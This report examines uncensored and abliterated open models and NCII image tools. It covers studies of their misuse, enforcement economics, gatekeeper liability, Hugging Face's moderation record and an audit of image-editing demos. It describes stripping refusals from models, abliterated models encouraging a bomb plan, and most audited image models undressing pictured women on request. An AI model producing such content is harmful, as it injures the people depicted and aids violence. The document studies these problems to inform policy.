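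The tests show less about what the hobbyist contributed. Nearly all of the model's skill came from Z.ai, and the original safeguards were already easy to bypass. An abliterated copy saves users from having to bypass them, which may matter most to those who don't know how.

### What people have used them for

*Consiglieres in the Shadow*, from August 2025, is the broadest search for actual misuse. Installing and questioning each of the more than 700,000 models on Hugging Face would have taken too long, so Lin and colleagues collected 17,104 likely candidates, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored". They then examined how these were related. For example, a model trained on a collection of toxic answers is probably uncensored even if its description doesn't say so, and so is any compressed copy.

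The researchers represented these relationships as a network of models and datasets. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as safety-trained, then used them to train a program that classified the rest by their descriptions and their neighbours in the network. The program correctly classified 98.85% of the labelled models held back for testing, compared with 74.18% for a keyword search. It identified 11,598 uncensored models among the 17,104 candidates.

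To check the result, the team put 55 harmful requests to 84 models classed as uncensored. These models answered 69% without refusing, compared with 23% for 22 safety-trained models. The classification therefore seems to be a sound guide to how models behave, but it doesn't show how many people remove refusals, because about three quarters of the 11,598 models were compressed copies and some were original models that had never had refusals. One of these originals was GPT-J-6B, which the sellers of the criminal chatbot WormGPT claimed to use.

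The team then looked for services built on the models:

| Where they looked | Starting point | Uncensored models in use | What for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven directories of AI applications | 853 applications advertised as uncensored | 52 applications | Adult role-play (37), general chat (15), hacking and malicious code (10), adult stories (8) |
| GitHub | 1,045 repositories | 229 applications | Mostly harmless; 14 for adult role-play or stories |
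| Three criminal forums | 16,106 listings | 32 listings | Mainly adult role-play, malicious code and hacking |

The count of 52 applications is a minimum, since the team could identify the underlying models in only 65 of the 188 services it thought relevant. But the team counted all adult role-play as malicious, including role-play that is legal between adults, and only ten of the 52 offered hacking or malicious code. The paper's GitHub result is also far below the 25% that 10a Labs later classed as malicious in a larger collection, which shows how much these figures depend on definitions.

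Muah.AI, a service with more than 14,000 active users, sold erotic role-play for $19.99 to $99.99 a month. Two of the models it offered were copies of Dolphin, a hobbyist's open model, renamed "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)". Journalists had reported that the service held prompts describing child sexual abuse. Muah.AI banned such prompts and began removing them, but some users disguised them, for instance by having an adult character play a "baby daughter". The case links open models to a service that people used for abusive material, but it doesn't establish which model answered which prompt.

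On the criminal forums, 20 of the 32 listings promoted applications and the rest gave advice on building them. One user posted a script for a private "DarkGPT" and recommended several uncensored models for it. This is good evidence that criminals want these models and help each other use them. The researchers did not trace any listing to a victim or a financial loss.

Evidence of misuse by individuals is even thinner. In the NPR report, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research explosives for an attack on a building, and a member of a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to another member who wanted to make scam calls. Neither account shows that an attack or a scam followed. Because people run the models on their own computers, even serious misuse could leave little trace.

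### Sexual images of real people

The link to harm is more direct with image models, because the image itself harms the person it depicts. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) draws on more than a hundred sources about AI-generated non-consensual intimate imagery. It reports that people have fine-tuned open image models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux into tens of thousands of variants designed to produce such images, mostly of women. Victims suffer psychological, financial and reputational harm, and some withdraw from life online.

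That figure counts models, and the number of pictures or victims could be much larger or smaller. But it does show what the models are for. The maker of an uncensored text model can say that novelists and security researchers use it, but a model designed to produce sexual images of people without their consent has no such alternative use.

The clearest indication that fine-tuning matters for child abuse imagery is Casper and colleagues' finding that modified open-weight models are the most common tools for making it. Ding and colleagues note that models can still generate such material after their developers have filtered the training data, so a careful original developer may not be able to prevent it. In the US, a federal law requires platforms to take down non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) when someone reports it, nearly 50 state laws offer varying protection, and state attorneys general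 have written to search engines and payment companies. Ding and colleagues argue that because each measure targets a different technology, models and apps that disappear are soon replaced.

### Would the harm have happened anyway?

A maker can admit that people misuse a model and still argue that the model made no difference. Under this marginal-risk objection, only the harm a model adds to what people could already do with search engines, older software or other AI counts. The deepfake developers made a version of this objection when they said that users would switch to a rival program.

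Some evidence suggests that people can do similar harm without uncensored models. Ordinary chatbots with their refusals intact have also helped people to plan violence and produce child abuse imagery, according to WYSU. In December 2025, users of the social network X generated thousands of sexualised images of women and girls with Grok, a closed model. Of the 52 web applications in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, 71% also offered closed or safety-trained models. Their operators could still offer those models if they lost access to uncensored ones, although customers might like them less.

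Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, applied the objection to GLM-5.3. More than a month after its release, he saw little public evidence of new damage and concluded that even an open release of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model would have been "more or less fine". A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, which some called "Black October", followed in October 2026. Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous and that "fine" may have been the wrong word. He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, since someone who can exploit Firefox must still get people to visit the malicious page. The October disclosures don't settle the matter, because defenders also look for flaws and closed models can find them.

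Critics reply that more people do something when it becomes easier. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the finished models to everyone is different. Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds most cybercriminals back, so a private AI agent could help them by speeding up many tasks at once. If he is right, testing whether a model provides one crucial piece of information would miss most of its effect. His argument is a forecast, and it was about GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3.

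Weidmann's comparison with a search engine is also weak because a web page of instructions can't respond to a lonely person with encouragement. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US government-supported counterterrorism centre, told NPR that some abliterated models cheerfully praise a user's idea of building a bomb. But parents have also accused ordinary chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves, so the danger isn't confined to uncensored models.

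Nobody has directly measured what users would have done without uncensored models. A researcher would have to compare similar people with and without access to them, or track what users did after a popular model disappeared. Without such studies, the objection is a reason to doubt large claims about harm, but it doesn't show that the harm is zero.

The strength of the marginal-risk objection also depends on whose contribution is being judged. Uncensored models as a whole may make a considerable difference while one more upload makes almost none, because a user who can't find one copy will find another. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that 3,826 of its 11,598 models were also on at least one of five other hosting sites. The objection is therefore strongest for a hobbyist who abliterates a model that others have already abliterated. It is weaker for Weidmann, whose tool brought in hundreds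 of new producers, and for someone who trains a LoRA of a woman nobody else has targeted. Another person could still make sexual images of her with a "nudifier" app and a single photograph, but they would first have to decide to target her.

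## What could a duty ask of one person, and when do people comply?

A duty on individuals has to suit the kind of model, because one more copy of a widely available model matters far less than the only model of a particular woman's face. It also has to give people a reason to comply, even if they use pseudonyms and live outside the country that imposes it.

### Six possible duties

A law, a licence or a hub's rules could require one person to do any of the following. The burden given for each task is a rough judgment based on what the task involves, not a measurement.

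| Duty | Likely cost to a hobbyist | Where it could lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Not publishing | All the benefits of sharing, including recognition and donations | New tools; models of people nobody else has targeted |
| Labelling the model as uncensored | Minutes | Developers who would otherwise use it unknowingly |
| Documenting what changed and how | An hour or two | The same developers; hubs tracing related models |
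| Testing before release | Hours of work and computing for each model | Fine-tunes whose refusals weakened by accident |
| Restricting downloads | Time spent reviewing requests, and a smaller audience | Models with no copies elsewhere |
| Answering reports | A working contact address and occasional deletions | Models of real people |

Labelling takes little effort, but requiring it would change little for most makers of uncensored models, who already do it because the label attracts users. A compulsory label would matter more for merges and for fine-tunes whose makers hadn't noticed that the model had stopped refusing harmful requests. Testing would help these makers too. A basic refusal test could be largely automatic, but judging whether a model gives real help with a weapon takes expertise that few hobbyists have.

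Labels do much less for the victims of sexual deepfakes, because the harm comes from using someone's likeness without consent, whether or not viewers believe the picture is real. Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI/ML Deepfake Research is Misaligned with AI-Generated Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery* that forums devoted to these images already mark them as fake.

A duty to answer reports suits models of real people better than uncensored text models, since the subject can recognise herself and ask for the model's removal. She has to find the model first, though, and Qiwei and colleagues criticise existing laws for often leaving that to victims. An uncensored text model has no such subject, so it is less clear who would complain or how the maker should respond. For both kinds of model, deleting the model or restricting downloads does not affect copies people already have.

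### The deterrence condition

In the simplest economic account, a person complies when the expected penalty is greater than the benefit of not complying. The expected penalty is the chance of being caught multiplied by the sanction.

In this example with invented numbers, an uploader living abroad under a pseudonym values publishing an uncensored model at $300, counting donations, recognition and enjoyment. The law forbids publication and sets a fine of $20,000. The authorities have a 5% chance of identifying the uploader and, if they do, a 10% chance of getting a foreign court to enforce the fine. The chance of paying is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, so the expected penalty is only $100 and the uploader publishes.

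| Invented case | Expected penalty | Benefit of not complying | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 fine for publishing | 0.5% × $20,000 = $100 | $300 | No |
| $100,000 fine for publishing | 0.5% × $100,000 = $500 | $300 | Yes |
| $100,000 fine, but the uploader owns only $5,000 | 0.5% × $5,000 = $25 | $300 | No |
| $20,000 fine for omitting a label | 0.5% × $20,000 = $100 | $10 | Yes |
| A hub closes 40% of offending accounts, and the uploader values the account at $1,000 | 40% × $1,000 = $400 | $300 | Yes |

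People may comply with a duty that is easy to meet, even when enforcement is weak. A hub can also deter someone whose name it doesn't know by threatening to close their account, if they value it. That threat would work better on a prolific publisher such as huihui-ai than on the many producers who publish a single model.

This calculation assumes that people know the law and can estimate the odds, which is often untrue. It also leaves out conscience. The deepfake developers whom Widder and colleagues interviewed refused to help people make pornography, although no law required them to.

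### People who cannot pay

The uploader with $5,000 is an example of the judgment-proof problem, where someone owes more than they can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person treats the threat of a $100,000 judgment like a threat of $30,000, because they have nothing more to lose.

Shavell's model shows how this affects precautions. Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the loss if one happens. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. Under strict liability, a person pays for any harm they cause, however careful they were. But a risk-neutral person whose assets, y, are less than L will minimise x + p(x)y instead. Extra care saves that person less than it saves the victims, so the person takes too little care, or none if y is small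 enough.

A negligence rule reduces the problem, because people who take reasonable care owe nothing even if harm follows. Suppose, again with invented odds, that $500 of precautions would cut the chance of a $100,000 loss from 2% to 1%. The precautions are worth taking because they prevent $1,000 of harm on average. Under strict liability, they would reduce the expected liability of the person with $30,000 by only $300, so that person would skip them. Under negligence, the same person would face an expected liability of $600 without the precautions and none with them, so spending the $500 is cheaper.

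For hobbyists, this favours a short list of specific steps over open-ended responsibility for whatever users do. But a negligence rule still requires someone to find the uploader. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that scholars should separate people who can't pay from people nobody can catch, which earlier writers had treated as one problem. A pseudonymous hobbyist may well pose both problems.

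Shavell considers several other remedies, and most fit hobbyists badly:

- **Compulsory insurance** works if insurers can see how careful a customer is. If they can't, full cover removes the customer's reason to take care. An insurer would have trouble checking someone who releases a new model nearly every day.
- **Minimum assets** would keep out people who could cause more harm than they could pay for. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), he warns that such rules can wrongly exclude people with little money. A hobby that requires only a home computer would become one for the rich.
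- **Safety regulation** can require precautions in advance, but the regulator has to know which precautions work.
- **Criminal penalties** can deter people who have no money to lose, and some legislators have chosen them for tools that make child abuse images. Imprisonment is expensive for society, however, and the police still have to find the person.

The remaining option is to make someone else liable, preferably someone with money and some control over the person causing the harm.

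### When to hold a gatekeeper responsible

In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asks when the law should hold gatekeepers liable for misconduct they could have disrupted, which he calls gatekeeper liability. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, recounts Kraakman's four conditions for it. Practicable penalties must fail to deter serious misconduct, and gatekeepers must lack enough reason of their own to prevent it. Gatekeepers must also be able to stop it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoers have, and the law must be able to get them to detect it at reasonable cost. Kraakman also took into account the burden on innocent people who use the same service.

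Pseudonymous uploaders are hard to fine, which helps to meet the requirement about penalties. Whether there is serious misconduct depends on the model. Making a LoRA to produce sexual images of a real person without her consent is clearly serious misconduct, but an uncensored model used for writing novels is much harder to condemn.

Redistributors can act as gatekeepers and restrain producers by refusing to convert their models, but producers can then convert the models themselves with the same free tools or ask someone else. Bulk converters such as RichardErkhov would also have to inspect thousands of ordinary models to find a few uncensored ones.

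Hubs are better placed to enforce a duty because they can delete files and close accounts without identifying anyone, and they can easily find most labelled models with a keyword search. But uploaders can turn to other hosting sites, as many already do. A strict rule might also encourage makers to give their models innocuous names, which would make them harder for the hub to find, but also for users.

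Payment companies put pressure on Civitai, which depends on paying customers, but they have little influence over someone who posts files for free. Their effect on commercial services can be large. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) cites research on vDOS, a service that sold online attacks. After PayPal cut it off, only 11% of the customers who had paid by PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until police arrested its operators.

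Gatekeeper liability can also discourage a company from looking for misconduct. Zittrain describes two American defamation cases about early online services. In 1991 a court cleared CompuServe, which it believed could not screen users' posts. In 1995 another court held Prodigy to a stricter standard because Prodigy did screen posts. Companies therefore had a reason to stop screening, until Congress changed the law in 1996.

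*Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) reviews a similar problem with employers. If a company must pay for all its employees' misconduct, an investigation may only produce evidence against it. One solution is to make the company liable when it fails to take reasonable steps to monitor its employees. The equivalent for a hub would be a duty to search for obvious cases and act on complaints, without automatic liability for every bad file. Australia's online safety regulator has gone further, using a hub's terms of service to place a duty on uploaders.

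### What happened to attack-for-hire services

The best measurements come from a different online trade, "booter" websites, which sell denial-of-service attacks that overload a victim's internet connection with unwanted traffic. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and customers need little skill. Like some makers of uncensored models, booter operators describe their product as a security testing tool, though people mostly use it illegally.

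Collier and colleagues used decoy computers, which attackers mistook for equipment they could exploit, to count attacks. They modelled the weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the upward trend and for seasonal changes such as school holidays, then looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected level. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used similar methods on four sets of attack data to study later police operations. In the table, the figures up to 2018 come from the earlier paper and the rest from the later one.

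| Measure | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% fall | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing of a man linked to vDOS, December 2017 | 24% fall | 3 weeks |
| British police adverts, December 2017 to June 2018 | Growth stopped in the UK but not in the US | About six months |
| Police take down Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% fall | 3 weeks |
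| Sentencing over the Mirai attack software, and other actions, October 2018 | 40% fall | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 domains and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% fall | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% fall | At most about six weeks |
| Police seize 13 domains, May 2023 | No clear change | None |

The longest fall came after the owner of HackForums, a private gatekeeper, closed the section following a phone call from an FBI agent. Some users moved to a new forum, which attracted almost 800 members before it closed in 2018. The same 13 weeks also included a police operation against booter customers in December 2016, when officers in several countries arrested 34 people and questioned and cautioned 101. That operation is the closest parallel to enforcing a duty against individuals, but its effect can't be separated from that of closing the section.

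Collier and colleagues also started from the falls in the data and matched them to known events, which makes it easier to credit an event with a fall that had another cause. Still, *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) independently supports some of the findings. It examined traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and also found a temporary reduction after the December 2018 seizures. One of the booters was soon operating under a new domain.

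The December 2022 operation hit the 48 largest booters, about half of those then running. More than half of the seized sites returned, typically within a day, but their new addresses drew 80–90% fewer visits. Another 23 booters never came back. The number of attacks nevertheless recovered within about six weeks, perhaps because customers found new services or other ways to attack. Vu and colleagues add that attacks often decline around Christmas, so the operation may have caused only part of the initial fall.

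If uncensored models followed the same pattern, enforcement could drive many makers away and shrink the audience of those who return, without lastingly reducing use. The effect might well be smaller, because a booter's customers need its servers for each attack, whereas a downloaded model keeps working after a hub deletes the original. In their slides for *Booting the booters*, Collier and colleagues also describe the success of interventions in this market as unusual, and attribute it partly to booters' need for people to do the tedious job of running servers. An uploader has no such work once the file is online.

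*How to Disrupt a Market* (2026), a more recent study, suggests that it matters which part of a market the authorities disrupt. In the study, interfering with delivery reduced an illicit market's efficiency by 70%, while interfering with sellers' ratings had no effect, possibly because buyers relied on sellers they already knew. For a hub, the nearest equivalents would be removing a file and hiding its download count. Disrupting delivery also increased the leading seller's market share over time, which could make that seller more powerful but easier for police to target. According to the study, further work on real markets is needed.

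### Warnings and file-sharing

The British adverts cost only a few thousand pounds and didn't require police to identify anyone. People in the UK who searched Google for booters saw a notice that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on UK targets had grown throughout 2017 but were flat during the campaign, while attacks on American targets kept rising. The American figures serve as a comparison because the adverts appeared only in the UK. However, the data record where victims were, not attackers, so the researchers had to assume that most attackers and victims lived in the same country.

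The effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped. Police in other European countries later tried the same approach, and ONE Conference's *The effect of online ad campaigns on cybercrime* lists seven campaigns in six countries in 2021 and 2022. Vu and colleagues describe the short-term results as mixed. They also note that many booter users wrongly believed their attacks were legal, or at least that nobody would enforce the law. This helps to explain why a notice could change behaviour without higher penalties.

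Warnings have also shown some promise with people searching for child abuse material. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) reports that when Google changed the format and wording of its warning in several countries, people became less likely to trigger it again in the same search session, though some may have switched to different search terms or another search engine. A hub could show a similar notice to anyone uploading a model of a real person. It would probably have more effect on people who don't know the law than on those determined to break it.

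File-sharing offers a less precise lesson about penalties, because the evidence is a legal history rather than a measurement of what users did. In 1997, the US No Electronic Theft Act made it possible to prosecute individuals who deliberately shared copyrighted works online without permission, even if they made no money. Zittrain argues that the law could not return copying to its earlier level without more money for enforcement or a higher priority for it. The Act resembles a large fine with a tiny chance of collection. Record and film companies later won a Supreme Court case against Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software, but the victory had no practical effect on people's use of such programs. That case resembles action against a toolmaker after the tool has spread.

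### Should individuals have these duties?

Critics of duties on individuals can argue that documenting and testing a model is a greater burden for a hobbyist, who has to do it after work, than for a company, which can hire someone. Some people also remove a model's refusals in order to study how safety training fails, and a ban on publishing such models could prevent others from checking the results. An exemption for universities would not cover independent researchers.

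These are good arguments against requiring everyone to run expensive tests. They are weaker against requiring a label and a contact address, which take minutes to provide. A rule could reserve testing for the few accounts that receive most of the downloads. But popularity is a poor measure of danger for models of real people, because a single download can be enough to harm someone.

Free expression is a more difficult objection. Pressure on hubs could lead them to remove models meant for fiction or political debate along with models that serve no lawful purpose. CDT's *Shielding the Messengers* (2012) warns that making online services liable for users' content makes them less willing to host it. When a moderator is unsure about a hobbyist's model, deleting it may be safest for the hub, even if the model is legal.

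Supporters can reply that a narrow duty avoids most of this. A ban on publishing models designed to make sexual images of a real person without their consent doesn't restrict political speech or prevent a novelist from writing a villain. A ban on all models of real people would also restrict satire of politicians. A duty to label uncensored text models would let people keep publishing them, though it could become a serious burden if makers also had to reveal their names.

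According to MacCarthy's *Payment Intermediaries & Online Liability* (2010), supporters of gatekeeper liability argue that governments can't easily find wrongdoers online but intermediaries can. But *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) maintains that such liability is justified only if it deters misconduct more cheaply than the alternatives, which is difficult to establish. The article is about corporate misconduct, but the same test applies to a hub that must examine millions of lawful files.

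Enforcement would also be uneven. A maker who uses a real name and lives in the regulator's country is easy to fine, while one who hides abroad may do more harm at less risk. The effects of booter enforcement also varied by country. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on targets in the US and Germany fell, those on Russian targets showed no significant change, and those on Dutch targets more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police. A law that reached only identifiable makers could also lead them to use pseudonyms, leaving victims with nobody to contact.

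Hubs could apply the same rule to both kinds of maker, because they can close an account without knowing the owner's name or going to a foreign court. They would still need an appeals process, since a prolific maker could lose years of work if a hub closed their account by mistake, while someone with a throwaway account could return the same day.

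## What does Hugging Face forbid, and what does it remove?

Hugging Face can delete any file on its site and close any account, but its content policy doesn't ban uncensored models as such. It bans particular purposes and subjects, such as breaking into computers and making sexual images of people without their consent. Staff decide case by case how the policy applies to a model. In most publicly known cases, they removed some files and left similar ones online.

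### What the policy bans

The current text dates from 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, had recorded no change to it by 21 October 2026. (Some of the service's pages mention an update in May 2026, but that appears to be when it began tracking the policy.)

The policy forbids all sexual content involving minors. It also forbids other sexual content if people use it for harassment or create it "without explicit consent", according to ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*. The same list includes terrorist content, hate speech and invasions of privacy. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes a further ban on content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems" and on content meant to generate malicious code. Uploaders must also try to reduce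 the risk that others will use their files to generate child abuse or pro-terror material.

Neither list includes models without refusals. As Stokel-Walker notes, someone who removes a model's safeguards hasn't necessarily designed it for cyberattacks. The word "designed" means the maker's purpose matters, and far more makers advertise role-play or fiction than hacking. The ban on content that attempts to generate malicious code is harder to interpret, since it could cover any model that will write ransomware on request. But ordinary models sometimes do this if a user words the request cleverly, so a strict reading could forbid a large share of the models on the site.

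Hugging Face could still remove uncensored models, so leaving them online is its choice. A clause in ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* lets the company moderate other kinds of content "in response to evolving challenges posed by advancements in Machine Learning".

The same clause calls consent a "core value". Hugging Face adopted this idea in 2023, explaining in *Announcing our new Community Policy* that machine learning raised new questions about people's rights over their work, image and privacy. Consent is a good test for a model that depicts a real person, but it is little help with an uncensored text model, which depicts nobody.

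The policy can be difficult to apply even to models of real people. A LoRA that reproduces a woman's face could be used to make ordinary portraits or pornography. If its name or sample pictures are pornographic, it clearly breaks the rule. Otherwise, a moderator has to guess how people will use it.

### Labels, gates and reports

Hugging Face relies on a "Not For All Audiences" tag for lawful adult material. Visitors to a tagged model see a warning, which they can click through or switch off permanently in their settings. Authors usually add the tag themselves. Other users can propose it, but Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* told them in 2023 to wait for the author to accept the change. Under the current policy, staff can also add it after a report.

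Gating is a stronger measure. Hugging Face may ask an author to turn it on if users flag a model as high risk. But its effect depends on the author, and someone who wants a large audience has little reason to deny anyone access.

Reporting a model starts a public discussion on the model's page, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the site's current instructions. Reports about comments go to the moderation team. A woman who finds a model of herself would therefore have to draw attention to it among its users, unless she knows she can email the company. In 2023 Hugging Face asked model owners to make reasonable efforts to deal with reports. That may work when the owner has made an honest mistake, but someone who built a model to undress a particular woman is unlikely to help her.

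In the same newsletter, Hugging Face said it would examine potential harm case by case, looking at where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. Staff could make the model less visible, ask the owner to gate it or make it private, or disable access. ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* gives the current list, which also includes suspending or closing the owner's account. An owner can challenge a decision by complaining to the company or going to a certified dispute body. The policy sets no deadline for an answer and does not guarantee a warning before a suspension.

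### What the company has removed

In an early case, Hugging Face deleted several models that could make the Chinese president appear to sing, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. A co-founder who removed one of them said that making models for political purposes broke the terms of a separate piece of software, and that impersonation without consent broke Hugging Face's own terms. Similar models of Joe Biden stayed up, although the consent argument applied equally to him.

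Models for making sexual images of celebrities attracted more attention in July 2025. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* had reported that users were re-uploading models to Hugging Face after Civitai banned them, and the models were still available more than a week later. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, then described dozens of LoRAs for making pornographic images of famous women in *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. One, which produced a teenage-looking likeness of an actress, had been online for almost five months.

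Transformer sent the links to Hugging Face, and by 24 July the company had removed some but not all of the models. A video model of the same actress remained, with a description that mentioned a film from when she was 15. Nothing in its filename indicated it was for pornography, but it was stored among many models that clearly were. The most prolific uploaders also kept their accounts. A company spokeswoman said staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and encouraged people to report it.

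The model with the teenage-looking likeness was gone by June 2026, when Transformer published *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. Most of the uploaders still appeared to have accounts, though some or all of their files had disappeared. Transformer also found another user with more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of prominent people in and around politics. The filenames showed that the tools were meant for a pornographic image generator. A public complaint can evidently get particular files removed, but Hugging Face either wasn't looking for similar ones or was missing some that a filename search could have found.

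In early October 2026, Hugging Face also took down a text model, a modified GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. According to Stokel-Walker, other abliterated models by the same maker remained, including another version of GLM-5.3 whose files users could get only after accepting conditions. Other makers' models with openly offensive descriptions also stayed up, and Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only one.

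The deleted model may have breached the policy because of its stated purpose. If so, a maker could avoid removal by giving the same weights a blander name. But this doesn't explain the other openly advertised models, and the company may simply have acted on a complaint about one model.

Many more files disappeared with the Triangle104 account, which held 936 compressed copies. The account vanished after 10a Labs finished collecting data in March 2026. It is not clear who removed it or why, and its owner may have chosen to delete it.

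10a Labs says that copies of Triangle104's files still exist elsewhere, but not how many. Researchers could test the firm's argument for acting against a few redistributors by checking how many of the 936 models have another compressed copy and when each copy appeared.

These cases became public because journalists or researchers were already watching. Hugging Face may have deleted many other models without anyone noticing, so the cases are better evidence of inconsistency than of how often the company enforces its rules.

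### The arithmetic of removal

Originals in the 10a Labs census have an average of 2.4 copies each. If Hugging Face deletes only the original, the copies that remain are about 70% of the repositories (2.4 of 3.4).

The company could instead delete the 4,205 copies made by the three largest redistributors in the census: mradermacher (2,905), Triangle104 (936) and RichardErkhov (364). The table shows the effect of both approaches on all 11,635 originals and copies as they stood in March 2026, excluding merges.

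| What Hugging Face deletes | Accounts affected | Repositories deleted | Repositories left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every original | At least 1,055 | 3,471 (30%) | 8,164 (70%) |
| The three largest redistributors' copies | 3 | 4,205 (36%) | 7,430 (64%) |
| Both | At least 1,055 | 7,676 (66%) | 3,959 (34%) |

Acting against three accounts would delete more repositories than acting against more than a thousand producers. One of the three, Triangle104, is already gone. If nothing else had changed since March, the other two would hold 3,269 of the remaining 7,228 copies, or 45%.

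Counting repositories exaggerates what this would achieve. If Hugging Face deleted only the redistributors' copies, people with ordinary computers would lose some ready-made files that they can run easily. But someone else could convert the originals again, so a model would become unavailable only if its original had already disappeared.

Models also vary widely around this average. Deleting one of huihui-ai's heavily copied originals would typically leave about 90% of that model's repositories on the site. Other originals may have no copies, and deleting one of those would remove the model from the site completely.

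It would also matter whether Hugging Face deleted particular files or whole accounts. Closing RichardErkhov's account would remove about 70 ordinary models for every uncensored one.

Neither calculation measures use. If compressed repositories receive only about a tenth of downloads, as Sokhansanj's doubtful figure implies, originals matter much more to users than their 30% share of repositories suggests. Deleting the originals could interrupt most downloads, at least until people found a copy. How many people would look for a copy can't be predicted from a count of repositories, which also excludes copies in Ollama's registry and on people's own computers.

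### The audit of image-editing demos

Hugging Face has more control over the demos in its Spaces than over files that people download. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined these demos for the campaign group AI Forensics. They looked for safeguards in the demos' code, tested the underlying models and recorded what users asked for.

For the first part, they collected the most-liked demos in 14 categories on 25 June 2026. They then used an AI model, GLM-5.2, to review the code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% showed evidence that the author had added a check on the output, and none checked the user's request or picture. A letter from Senator Maggie Hassan of the Joint Economic Committee (2026) put the number of demos at nearly 500, so about 15 would have had a check. The true share may be somewhat higher, because reviewing the code can miss safeguards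 outside it, such as a filter on another company's server.

Missing filters would matter less if the models themselves refused to undress people. The researchers gave the models behind the nine highest-ranked image-editing demos a single six-word request to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture. Seven complied, without any attempt by the researchers to bypass safeguards. Hassan's letter and some press reports say that seven of nine demos complied, but the researchers tested the models behind the demos. Nine models are too few to give a precise rate, but enough to show that the ability was common among the most prominent tools.

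To find out what people wanted from such tools, Bouchaud and Semenzin published decoy image-editing demos that accepted a picture and a request but never produced an image. Users received a generic error message, and the researchers kept the request but no information about who had sent it. They didn't advertise the demos for sexual use, and they told users not to submit personal information or pictures they had no rights to.

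Over a week, the decoys received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Google's Gemma 4 model classed 73% of them as sexual, and the researchers checked some of its work by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83% (about 61% of all requests) asked for the person in the picture to be undressed or otherwise sexualised. Women made up 95% of the people targeted. Recognisable public figures appeared in only 3.6% of requests, so a policy focused on celebrities would miss most of these requests.

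The decoys recorded what people did when they thought the tool worked, which is better evidence than survey answers. But the researchers collected no identities, so they couldn't tell whether one person had sent many requests, and 73% of requests may not mean 73% of users. Someone who got an error might have reworded the request and tried again, and removing exact duplicates wouldn't correct for that. If people with sexual requests were more persistent, 73% would overstate their share of users.

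Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they didn't market the decoys as sexual tools. That is reasonable for demos marketed that way, but not for image-editing demos in general, because a new demo with no reputation could attract an unusual number of people whose requests other tools had refused. The researchers also couldn't establish how many of the people pictured were real. Still, hundreds of such requests in one week show substantial demand.

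The figures for minors are inconsistent. In the July audit, 6.7% of sexual requests targeted a minor, which is about 53 requests, or 4.9% of the total. An August follow-up, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), gives "up to 4.5%" but doesn't make clear whether this is a share of all requests or only of sexual ones. It would be about 36 requests if the share is of sexual requests, or about 49 if it is of all requests, which is close to the July figure, though rounding doesn't explain the gap. The July figure is better to use because its basis is clear.

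### Could Hugging Face check the demos automatically?

According to Hassan's letter, Hugging Face acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted. The company reportedly also said it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan results across the whole platform. Others argued that moderation was impractical because the demos consist of whatever code users write.

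AI Forensics responded with a prototype that tests the demos rather than monitoring their users. The group announced it on 5 August in an update to the audit's web page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). The program sends a picture of a person to a demo and asks for a sexual version. It then checks whether the result is sexual and whether the face still matches the original. Both checks are necessary because a sexual picture of an invented person isn't NCII.

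The tools for comparing faces and detecting nudity are freely available. Most demos are also easy for a program to operate. Of the 55 image-editing demos that Hugging Face ranked as most "trending", 83% used Gradio, a framework that generally lets other software send requests to a demo. Bouchaud and Faddoul ran the prototype on the site and found multiple demos that could undress people in images.

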